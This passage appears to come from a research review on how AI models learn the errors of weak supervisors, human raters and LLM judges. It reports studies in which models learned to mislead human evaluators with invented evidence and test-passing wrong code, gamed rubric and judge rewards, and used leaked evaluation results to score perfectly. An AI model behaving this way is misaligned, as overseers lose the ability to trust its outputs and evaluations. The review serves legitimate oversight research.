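In the last case, the student removed the random errors but kept the reproducible ones. Goldberg's formulas likewise removed the inconsistency in clinical psychologists' ratings but kept the biases.

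The second test again used full language models on the yes/no tasks. The researchers took correct labels and flipped as many as the small supervisor would have got wrong. Depending on the version, they flipped labels at random or flipped those for the longest questions, the shortest questions, the questions on which a correctly trained large model was least sure, or the questions it got right most confidently. Recovery varied widely between versions, even though every set of labels for a given task had the same accuracy.

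Students learned the errors much faster when the flips were on the longest questions than when the errors came from a real supervisor. They often kept improving throughout training when the flips were random. The one-half condition predicts this difference, because a random flip is unlikely on any particular question, while a student can use length to predict every flip on the longest ones.

In the third test, the researchers made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, in the form "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The recovered share of the gap fell to 0.002, from about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, it fell to 0.046 from about 0.8, though the results varied a lot between tasks.

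The supervisor's verdicts and the student's capability were the same as before, and the student could still work out many of the answers itself. But it could now read the verdict in the question instead of having to predict it, and this removed nearly all of the improvement. The test is an extreme case, because developers don't normally print the label in the question. Sycophancy is a milder case, because a user who states an opinion may be telling the model much of what it needs to predict a favourable rating.

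In these tests, accuracy is also a poor guide to choosing a supervisor. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this result for certain simple students that learn from several supervisors at once. For the same set of supervisor errors, such a student's results can vary widely depending on which errors reach it.

### Correct labels for easy questions only

Christiano's group worried about labels that are all correct but cover only questions people can judge. Burns and colleagues also studied a small version of this problem by training models on the correct moves for easy chess puzzles. They then tested the models on puzzles of every difficulty, including those rated above 2000, which usually only strong players solve.

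The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than any they had trained on. On the hardest puzzles, they did about as well as without any puzzle training, or slightly worse. On language tasks, training only on easier questions generally lowered accuracy, although large models often still did well. Poor results on hard questions aren't enough to show that a model is predicting its evaluator, because a model trained only on easy puzzles may just learn to look for the kind of move that solves them.

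### Whether the right answer stays readable

A student model that gives its supervisor's wrong answer may or may not still represent the right one internally. Researchers check with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true.

Burns and colleagues found that training a model on bad labels can make the truth easier for a probe to read from it. A probe trained on correct answers reached 72% accuracy on the original large model. After the model had trained on a weak supervisor's labels, the same kind of probe reached 78%, close to the 82% that the whole model reached when trained on correct answers. However, the probe needed correct answers, so this doesn't show how to find the truth without them.

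Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) designed a more direct test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name was Bob. In the arithmetic task, the error is to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so for 34 + 25 the model should accept 59 for Alice and 69 for Bob. They produced 96 of these "quirky" models from 12 tasks and 8 base models.

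They then trained probes only on prompts with Alice. In those prompts the correct answer and the model's output are almost always the same, so a probe could learn to detect either one. This is the same ambiguity as in the SmartVault example, but on a scale small enough to test. On prompts with Bob, where the two differ, probes on the middle layers still mostly matched the correct answer. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful prompts.

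A harder test trained probes on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. A probe's score was the chance that it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best type of probe scored 0.79. A probe that had learned Bob's errors would have scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers to hard questions would have scored 0.87, so the best type recovered about three quarters of the difference.

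The choice of layer mattered because probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth, although the truth was still present there. A probe on the final layer could read the truth almost as well for Bob as for Alice if it was trained on correct answers. Without those answers, a developer might get a probe that had learned something other than the truth. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe performed nearly as well on Alice's questions as it did at any layer. Choosing a layer this way requires no answers from Bob's prompts.

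They also tried to detect untruthful answers without determining the true ones. They recorded how the probes' outputs vary across the layers on Alice's easy questions, then looked for departures from that pattern. This method separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95 on the same scale, and did so almost perfectly on tasks where the models had learned Bob's errors well.

Quirky models may be an easy case, however. Their training rewarded correct answers whenever Alice's name appeared, so computing the truth was always useful. It is less useful when the evaluator makes the same mistake in every context. Recovery also depended on how the questions were worded. For one model, the average across probes fell from 63% to 41% when the researchers used a variety of question formats.

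Probes and similar methods may find the truth on the usual test questions because no other feature there is more prominent. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets in which another feature is more prominent than truth, as well as datasets with unbalanced answers or questions that have no definite answer. None of the techniques tested did reliably well on any of these challenges, and combining techniques helped only partly. In a model that has read a great deal of human writing, what a person would say could well be more prominent than the truth.

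### What newer models confirm

Later experiments have reproduced the basic effect. EleutherAI found that students outperformed their supervisors on all 21 datasets where there was room for improvement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested 12 pairs of openly available models on 15 of the original language tasks, using the confidence loss. The average accuracies were as follows.

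| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

By these averages, the students recovered about 46% of the gap. To separate copied mistakes from questions that were too hard for the student anyway, Goel and colleagues also looked at questions that the supervisor got wrong but a copy of the student model trained on correct labels got right. The student trained on the supervisor's labels answered 71.9% of these correctly. Each question had two possible answers, so on the other 28.1% it gave the supervisor's wrong answer.

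When the supervisor was right and the correctly trained student was wrong, the weakly supervised student was right 42.2% of the time. The supervisor therefore taught it some things it didn't know, as well as bringing out what it already knew. This means the correctly trained student isn't a true ceiling, since a student that combined its own knowledge with its supervisor's could reach 89.2%.

Students gained less when their mistakes already resembled the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after controlling for the two models' difference in accuracy. Across 130 models, the researchers also found that more capable models from different developers make more similar mistakes. If that continues, a student's own judgement will protect it less against a model supervisor's errors. But they compared models of similar ability, so the result doesn't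 directly show that weak and strong models are becoming more alike.

Ordinary methods still give poor results on preferences. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and the newer Qwen3-4B as the student, and took care to remove patterns that would let the student guess the answers. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences, and the best recovered 23% of the gap.

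They then gave the problem to a team of AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, which reached 97% in five days. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming questions, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. The 97% result is the largest improvement on the 2023 results, and it means that weak labels need not limit a student as much as those earlier results suggested.

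But the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and learn how each scored against the correct answers. A developer whose only evaluator is the weak one couldn't score attempts this way. The agents also found ways to score well that didn't depend on the supervisor, such as choosing the most common answer to a mathematics problem, which was usually right.

The researchers tried one of the successful methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using the company's own training system. The method estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each example and combines that estimate with the student's initial prediction. The gain was half a percentage point, which was within the noise. The student's initial predictions on that data were too weak to correct the labels, though the researchers suspect they could have elicited better ones with a different prompt.

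These experiments all train students on labels. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) instead examined reinforcement learning with few examples, with noisy rewards, and with rewards that didn't come from correct answers. In some models, reward and real performance rose together for a long period. Others reached a high reward quickly and had mostly memorised. The best predictor of which happened was whether a model's written reasoning supported its final answers before this training began. Llama 3.2 3B failed in all three settings at first, but succeeded after extra training on mathematical text and worked reasoning. As with labels, the outcome depended heavily on what the student could do beforehand.

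### From small models' errors to human errors

The experiments are meant to simulate people supervising models more capable than themselves, but Burns and colleagues list two main reasons why the results may be too optimistic.

Large language models are trained on so much human writing that they are already good at predicting what people will say, but this training doesn't prepare them to predict a smaller model's mistakes. A human evaluator's errors may therefore be much easier for them to copy. If so, results with human supervision would fall somewhere between those of the ordinary experiments and those of the experiment with the verdict in the prompt, but experiments with small supervisors cannot show where.

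The second reason is that the students' training data probably covered many of the test questions, since simple science facts are all over the internet with people's correct answers attached. A model with abilities beyond any person's would have no such examples, and its knowledge might be harder to bring out. The image experiment avoids part of this problem, because the DINO students had never seen a label and still closed around half the gap.

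A small model's errors also differ in kind from a human evaluator's, because a small model mostly fails for lack of ability. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) argues that errors under weak supervision tend to be systematic, and traces them to failures of reasoning or social biases. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), five people labelled examples for a task at which language models are much better than humans. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test questions. A developer who checked only the consistency of such labels would have no reason to distrust them.

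The same study shows a limit to how far a student can rely on its own judgement. The researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked a model to pick the better of two poems, without telling it about the preference. Their method, which uses no outside labels, did no better than guessing. A student can use its prior knowledge to correct a supervisor's mistakes about arithmetic or the content of a photograph, but not about a rule that only the supervisor knows, because the student can learn that rule only from the supervisor's labels.

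The percentages from these experiments are therefore a poor guide to results with human evaluators. The dependence on predictability is more likely to carry over, because it appeared with both simple classifiers and large language models and follows from how the score works, whoever makes the errors. To learn how predictable human errors are to a capable model, researchers need labels from people. Burns and colleagues suggested using third-graders as supervisors, since children make human mistakes on questions that adults can check.

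## Experiments with human and automated judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the main controlled test with people as evaluators. The researchers trained language models for approval on tasks with known answers, then asked people to judge the models' work from before and after training. Because the researchers had the answers, they could tell whether training had improved the work or only people's opinion of it.

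### Three rewards and two tasks

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards: correctness (Y in the notation used so far), the rating a person gives under a time limit, and the training proxy, an automatic score that stands in for that person's rating. Only the proxy affects what the model learns.

A model can score well on a proxy without fooling anyone. Wen and colleagues mention a summarising model, trained on a simple automatic score, whose summaries were barely readable, so any reader would have rejected them. It was unclear whether training on a more realistic proxy would produce answers that also mislead people.

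In the reading task, the model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and a question about it with two possible answers. It had to choose one answer and argue for it. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average. The reading model was Llama 2 and the programming model was Deepseek-Coder, each with 7 billion parameters. For reading, the researchers tried two reward models as proxies. One was trained on people's ratings of arguments about the same kind of question, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots.

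The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 programmers, who had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. They judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from before or after training, and nobody judged the same question twice. They earned more money for correct verdicts. The researchers had already dropped candidates who did badly in a practice round, including readers who agreed with whatever the model argued.

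### Approval rose and correctness did not

| Set-up | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific proxy | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena proxy | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first set-up, readers ended up doing worse than chance.

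Carelessness doesn't explain this. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. A few gullible people didn't produce the averages either, since the error rate rose for 71% and 76% of the readers in the two reading set-ups and for 90% of the programmers. With only ten programmers, though, the last result is barely significant (p = 0.049).

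The evaluators' comments help explain what changed. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but the early inventions were sometimes nonsensical, while the later ones looked authoritative. Its early arguments sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made them easier to recognize as wrong. Training made its arguments more consistent. After training, the programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer of the obvious errors that people look for first. Training removed many of the mistakes that evaluators catch and left the rest, as the selection argument predicts for a judge with a consistent blind spot.

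As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. This time correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than under the proxies. The judges often found the new arguments unconvincing, since training had not rewarded the models for arguing well. The control suggests that the proxy, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the misleading answers.

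The researchers also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe. It did little better than guessing on the model trained for approval, although a similar probe had been almost perfect at detecting flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. A method that can read the truth from models built to make errors on cue, like the "quirky" models, may therefore fail on models that acquire their errors in ordinary training.

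### A test program as the evaluator

Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to fit a reward model for code, so they used an automated proxy instead of human raters during training. They observed that people evaluating programs wrote 2.4 simple tests on average, so the proxy rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, meaning the two that programs from the untrained model passed most often.

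Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the two tests use the lists [1, 2, 3] and [5]. A program that returns the last number is wrong but passes both tests every time, so the tests' error is completely predictable.

The two-test check's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with those of the human evaluators, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person and another. The full set of tests, which measures correctness, reached only 0.49. The crude check therefore predicted what people would approve better than correctness did.

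What the model learned from two tests also worked on tests it had never seen. After training, its wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator made up on the spot. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

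Adding tests shrinks this blind spot only if the program under test can't bypass them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes trials in which AI agents had access to folders containing results of earlier evaluations. Runs that used these results scored 100% on all six sets of tests, compared with 35.3% to 88.9% for clean runs.

### Objections and a failed replication

Three minutes may be too short to check an argument against a passage of that length. Readers were already wrong more than 40% of the time before training, so they had little ability to judge. The time limit was the same before and after training, so it can't explain the rise by itself, but the rise might have been much smaller with an hour per answer. Hurried raters are common in practice, though, and difficult tasks may affect raters in a similar way. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues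 (2025) had people assess several chatbots in three rounds and found that they relied more on fluency and other surface cues as the tasks became denser. The study didn't vary the time limit, so it can't show how much extra time would help.

Model size also matters, because a model that can't solve a problem can raise its approval only by making wrong answers more convincing, while a stronger model can also raise it by answering correctly. Models with 7 billion parameters were small even in 2024, so the results may not carry over to models that could have solved most of the problems.

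The most serious objection came from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who had set out to build on the work. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports on the code behind the experiments. In the reading task, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument but not the passage, so they could hardly reward anything except how the argument sounded. The model in training received only the opening of the passage, which GPT-4o estimated left out information needed for the right answer in 86% to 88% of cases.

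Neither the judge nor the model, then, had much access to the truth. A judge without the passage would accept right and wrong answers at similar rates, so what Rad and colleagues call J must have been close to zero. The model had almost no way to raise its score except by being more persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with the original code and, like Wen and colleagues, found that the reward rose but accuracy didn't. They then gave both the judge and the model the whole passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. When they kept the new model and prompts but cut the passages again, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

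They corrected only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. A model with 72% accuracy still gets 28% of answers wrong, and nobody has measured whether people find those answers more convincing than before. Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check everything in a long document. That is true, but a hurried reader with the passage at hand can still look up a quotation, which their reward models couldn't do. The published paper also didn't mention that the passage was missing.

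The reading results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training. They show what happens when everyone involved has almost no way to determine the truth. The programming result is stronger evidence. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short there too, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but most problems were complete, and passing two tests is some evidence that a program works. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that these experiments measure how strongly that incentive operates in standard training.

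*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also offers some support. After a model was trained on feedback, more than 80% of its answers received the evaluator's top rating, a 48% increase. In a test about product advice, four kinds of misleading language became more common, including empty rhetoric and statements that are true but give a false impression. The increases were smaller on political questions, from about 4% to 10%. These figures measure how the model wrote, which is a less direct test than counting wrong answers that people accept.

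### Training against a model's verdict

Wen and colleagues needed 150 hours of human evaluation, and most later experiments have used language models as judges instead. The researchers hold back an answer key or a stronger judge to find out what the training judge missed. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes such a judge's score as a sum:

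score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias includes higher scores for long answers, for agreement with the user and for answers that contain claims about their own quality. Training can raise the score through either of the first two terms. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a constant bias does not distort comparisons over time, because it shifts all of a judge's scores equally. If the training judge's scores diverge from another judge's during training, the answers must have changed in a way that only one judge rewards.

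In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) used school mathematics problems, which have unambiguous answers. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote several answers to each problem and judged them itself, without an answer key. Training then made answers like the accepted ones more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers to new problems, up from 72%, but accuracy had stayed at about 20%.

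The wrong answers had become more convincing to other models as well, including models from other developers and a larger one:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the training judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| The first three, if all must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

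The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than before, so length doesn't explain why it accepted them. They had a tidy structure and bad arithmetic. Zhou also ran a control like that of Wen and colleagues, with the answer key as the reward. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy stayed almost the same.

The 20% accuracy is artificial, however. Zhou had the model answer without written reasoning to keep its accuracy low, since a judge can overrate only answers that are wrong. If a is the model's accuracy, f the judge's false positive rate and m the share of right answers it rejects, then

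pass rate − accuracy = (1 − a)·f − a·m,

which can never be more than 1 − a. At 20% accuracy the gap could reach 80 points, and it reached 74. When the model was allowed to reason, it started at 76% to 88% accuracy, depending on its size, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. On a set of factual questions where it was already 89% truthful, the judge slightly underrated it. Zhou's result therefore applies mainly to tasks at the edge of a model's ability, and even there the outcome varies. With a Gemma model in both roles, the judge's pass rate became inflated in three of five training runs and stayed flat in the other two.

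Selection alone can have the same effect. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems and let the same model choose the best. With one program per problem, the share of programs the judge passed was 20 points higher than the share that passed the tests. With 16 to choose from, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

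### Lists of criteria and stronger judges

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria such as "mentions the main side effect". In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions with a rubric-based judge. A panel of three leading models from different developers checked the judge's verdicts but played no part in training.

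With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score rose steeply while the panel's score levelled off. At regular intervals, the researchers measured the share of newly credited criteria that every panel member rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria, judged by the panel's majority vote. The error rate on ordinary answers was therefore a poor predictor of how much of the later improvement would be false.

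The judge made three main kinds of mistake, in roughly equal numbers. It gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when the required point was missing but could be guessed from context, and when the answer was merely on the right topic. Training made these mistakes more frequent but didn't change their proportions. A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often. With this judge, the panel rejected 15% to 28% of newly credited criteria, and that share didn't grow.

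Better judging did not make up for what the rubrics left out. Strong judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but strong judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct, relevant and concise. Even a judge that applies a rubric perfectly is a fallible evaluator if a false answer can satisfy the rubric.

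Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that score immediately with judges that reason in writing first. They used gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge, trained smaller judges to match its scores, and then trained other models against those smaller judges. With judges that scored immediately, the trained models eventually got nearly perfect marks from their own judge while the reference judge's marks fell. Larger judges only delayed this. With judges that reasoned first, the reference judge's marks rose too, which at first looks like a success.

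When the researchers read the answers, they found that the most successful model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, had stopped doing what users asked. In all of the roughly 100 cases they inspected, it produced text that misled the judge about what a good answer would be. This also worked on a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, where the small model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

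The reasoning judges had learned from the reference judge's written reasoning, so they probably missed the same flaws. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without those examples, the models trained against them fooled only their own judge. Ordinary accuracy again did not predict the outcome. A judge that reasoned and one that scored immediately using a rubric agreed with the reference judge almost equally well (0.893 and 0.897, where 1 is perfect), yet only the first led to answers that the reference judge rated highly.

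*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports gains from rubric-based training that held up when two judges from other model families evaluated the answers without the rubric. This is a counterexample to the idea that training against a model judge always ends in deception. The evidence would be stronger with an answer key, since Zhou and Liu and colleagues both found wrong or useless answers that several unrelated judges rated highly.

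### Which weakness a model exploits

A judge may have many flaws, and a model in training doesn't necessarily find the worst one. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied 14 kinds of empty or meaningless answer that some judges mark as correct. For each kind, they multiplied how often the untrained model gives it by how often the judge accepts it, and called the product its exposure.

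Suppose a model gives one kind of empty answer 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of those answers. The model gives another kind 1% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of those. In a training step with 256 answers, the first kind earns about six rewards and the second about two, so training reinforces the first kind sooner even though the judge is better at rejecting it. In the main experiments, a model learned to exploit such a flaw in 12 runs. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. One judge with 97.9% accuracy on ordinary answers was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while a judge with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in only one of three.

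The model exploited the flaw only on hard problems, which the untrained model solved about 17% of the time. In this form of reinforcement learning, a reward counts for more when the other answers to the same problem fail, so accepting an empty answer reinforces it strongly on a hard problem and very little on an easy one. But Lyu and colleagues had to plant the empty answers in the model's earlier training data. Without them, the model almost never produced empty answers and didn't exploit the flaw in 300 steps. The experiments can therefore help predict which known flaw a model will exploit first, but not how often it would find one on its own.

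Judges may also be least reliable on hard problems. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers and had models revise them with and without a hint from a simulated user. They then gave a judge pairs in which only the revision with the hint had fixed the error. The judge picked the fixed answer 87.7% of the time when it could have repaired that kind of error on the same question without a hint, and 72.2% of the time when it couldn't. The difficulty of the question therefore partly predicted the judge's mistakes.

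Developers can misjudge how reliable an automated judge is, just as the judge can misjudge a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote a model's instructions and ended up filling every explanation with the judge's preferred vocabulary. The developers had adjusted the judge until it agreed exactly with human labels 80% of the time on 15 of the 54 cases, but agreement across all 54 was 51.9%.

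## Observation: faulty answer keys and chatbots in use

In an experiment, researchers know where the evaluator is wrong because they chose its errors or set aside the correct answers. With systems already in use, they must first find the evaluator's errors and then check whether models repeat them. They have tried this with the answer keys of public benchmarks, false beliefs that are common in human writing, and chatbot users who are in the wrong.

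### Scores that are too high

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with an answer key. Suppose it has 1,000 questions, each with one right answer, and the key is wrong on 60. A model that always answers correctly scores 940, so a model that scores 960 must have given the key's wrong answer at least 20 times. In general, if w is the share of wrong keys and s is the model's score, the model matched a wrong key on at least

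s − (1 − w)

of the questions. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, mentions a real ceiling of this kind. Wrong keys limit the score that a model can realistically reach on ArabicMMLU, a set of exam questions in Arabic, to about 96%.

A score below the ceiling proves much less. The model with 940 points might have matched none of the wrong keys, or matched all 60 and missed 60 other questions. Auditors therefore need to compare how often a model gives the key's answer on the faulty questions with how often it gives the corrected one.

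The ceiling also depends on what is wrong with a question. Researchers at Stanford distinguish wrong keys from ambiguous questions and from grading faults, such as a program accepting "4" but rejecting "$4.00". If a question has two defensible answers and the key lists only one, a model that matches the key hasn't copied a mistake.

### Larger image models and faulty labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. ImageNet alone has 50,000 test photographs, so they first used a trained classifier to find suspicious labels. They used its predictions to estimate how often labellers confuse each pair of categories, such as tigers and cheetahs, and from this how many labels were wrong. They flagged that many photographs, starting with those where the classifier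 most strongly preferred another label. Five paid workers then looked at each flagged photograph and chose the original label, the classifier's suggestion, both or neither. The original label counted as an error if fewer than three workers supported it.

"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" reports errors in at least 3.3% of labels on average across ten test sets, and in 5.8% of those in ImageNet. The true figure for ImageNet may be close to 20%, because experts who examined a sample of unflagged photographs found problems with 16% of them. In more than half of those cases, though, the original label and the suggested alternative both fitted the picture.

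Northcutt and colleagues then compared 34 image classifiers. Over the whole test set, correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking. But on the 1,428 photographs where the workers had agreed on a different label, correcting the labels moved some models from one end of the ranking to the other.

| Model | Rank on the faulty labels | Rank on the corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large | 1 | 29 |
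| Xception | 2 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 20 | 2 |
| ResNet-18 | 34 | 1 |

NASNet, a much larger model than ResNet-18, was the best at reproducing the labellers' mistakes and among the worst at naming what was in these pictures. These mislabelled pictures make up only 2.9% of the usable test set, too few to affect the overall ranking. Northcutt and colleagues removed correctly labelled pictures at random and estimated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on corrected labels once mislabelled pictures made up about 9% of the set.

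Size does not always have the same effect. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. One difference is that the image models had trained on more than a million human labels, which gave them far more opportunity to learn the labellers' habits.

Part of the reversal may come from how the researchers chose the photographs. A ResNet-50 classifier flagged ImageNet's labels, and a photograph entered the comparison only if the workers agreed with the label it suggested. Other models of the same family would tend to predict the same labels, and would therefore do well on the corrected ones.

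The comparison also can't show why larger models matched the faulty labels. Northcutt and colleagues point out that the models may have learned the errors from similar ones in the training set, or that researchers may have tuned newer designs until they scored well on this test. Somebody would have to train the same models on corrected labels to separate these explanations.

### Audits of language benchmarks

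MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects, has a similar error rate. *Jais 3* cites a 2025 estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors, which is enough to change how models rank in the worst-affected subjects.

*From Small to Large* (2026) reports an audit of medical exam questions that twelve recent models had answered. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the answer keys of 612 questions without seeing any of the models' answers. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, then re-examined every key that the first had faulted. Together they rejected 125 keys as wrong, outdated, ambiguous or no better than an alternative. Most of the 612 were questions that the leading models disagreed about or that all twelve had missed, so the audit doesn't show that a fifth of the whole benchmark is faulty.

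When the researchers removed the 125 questions, every model's accuracy rose by two to three points, so the models must have matched the rejected keys less often than the remaining keys. The only change in the ranking was between two DeepSeek models that had been tied. On 94 questions where all twelve models were marked wrong, at least eight had given the same answer, and the reviewers rejected the key for 59 of those questions. In those 59 cases, the models seem to have agreed because they were right.

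That conclusion depends on the reviewers, which were also models. Goel and colleagues found that capable models tend to make similar mistakes, so the reviewers may have rejected some correct keys.

Audits like this are also least likely to find the errors that models copy most completely, because they look mainly at questions that models appear to get wrong. If every model has learned the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, they all appear to be right, and auditors have little reason to suspect the question. *Jais 3* describes this limit of its own audit of 15 Arabic test sets. The medical audit included only 60 questions that all twelve models had "solved".

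Test programs can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct answers. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was for a time the standard test of whether models can fix bugs in real software. Three engineers had checked each problem. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of those problems had tests that could reject working code.

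That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A programmer who fixes every bug but can't guess the tests' unstated requirements might score only about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so there was little room left for better programming to raise the score.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) excluded the tasks that an automated audit had flagged, then recalculated the public rankings for this benchmark and for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks for AI agents. Some models moved up and others down, by different amounts. One faulty task required an agent to save a model's files, but the test accepted one standard folder layout and silently rejected another.

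### Shared mistakes and leaked answers

A model may match a wrong answer key because it has learned the same mistake as the key's author. It may also have seen the key, since benchmarks are often public and their questions and answers can end up in training data. A shared mistake will affect the model's answers to new questions on the same topic, whereas a leaked answer inflates the score but may not affect anything else.

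The kind of mistake in an answer key helps show whether a model that repeats it has seen the key or made the same error independently. If a key gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, many people share that error, and a model could have learned it from many sources. But if a typist entered C for a question whose answer is obviously B, a model that had never seen the key would match the error only by chance. A model that matches many such errors has probably seen the answers.

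*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) describes a reward model that may have learned a benchmark's wrong answers. Item response theory, which comes from exam design, estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, so a question that strong test-takers miss more often than weak ones is suspect. One leading reward model agreed with 78% of the labels this method identified as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. If a common human misconception explained the agreement, the other models should have shown it too. Land considers the result consistent with leaked answers, or with a developer tuning the model too closely to the benchmark.

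*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports the opposite result on the task of choosing which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. Human reviewers corrected the published answer key, which changed the answers to 211 test items. A model that had memorised the old key would have lost points on those items, but GPT-5.5 gained 190 points and lost 5. It can't have memorised the corrected answers, because they didn't exist when OpenAI trained it. However, models helped select which labels people reviewed, so the 211 items may include too many for which models' answers already differed from the old key.

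Leaked solutions were OpenAI's second reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified. Leaks and faulty tests make each other worse, because a model exposed to the original fix can reproduce details that the tests require but the problem description omits.

### TruthfulQA and imitated falsehoods

A model trained to predict human text also learns the falsehoods in it. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it is likely according to the model's training text. For example, GPT-3 answered that people who crack their knuckles a lot may develop arthritis. People often write this, so a closer fit to the training text could make the mistake more likely. GPT-3 also gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123, which is 152,643. It made this mistake because it had failed to learn multiplication, and a closer fit would have helped.

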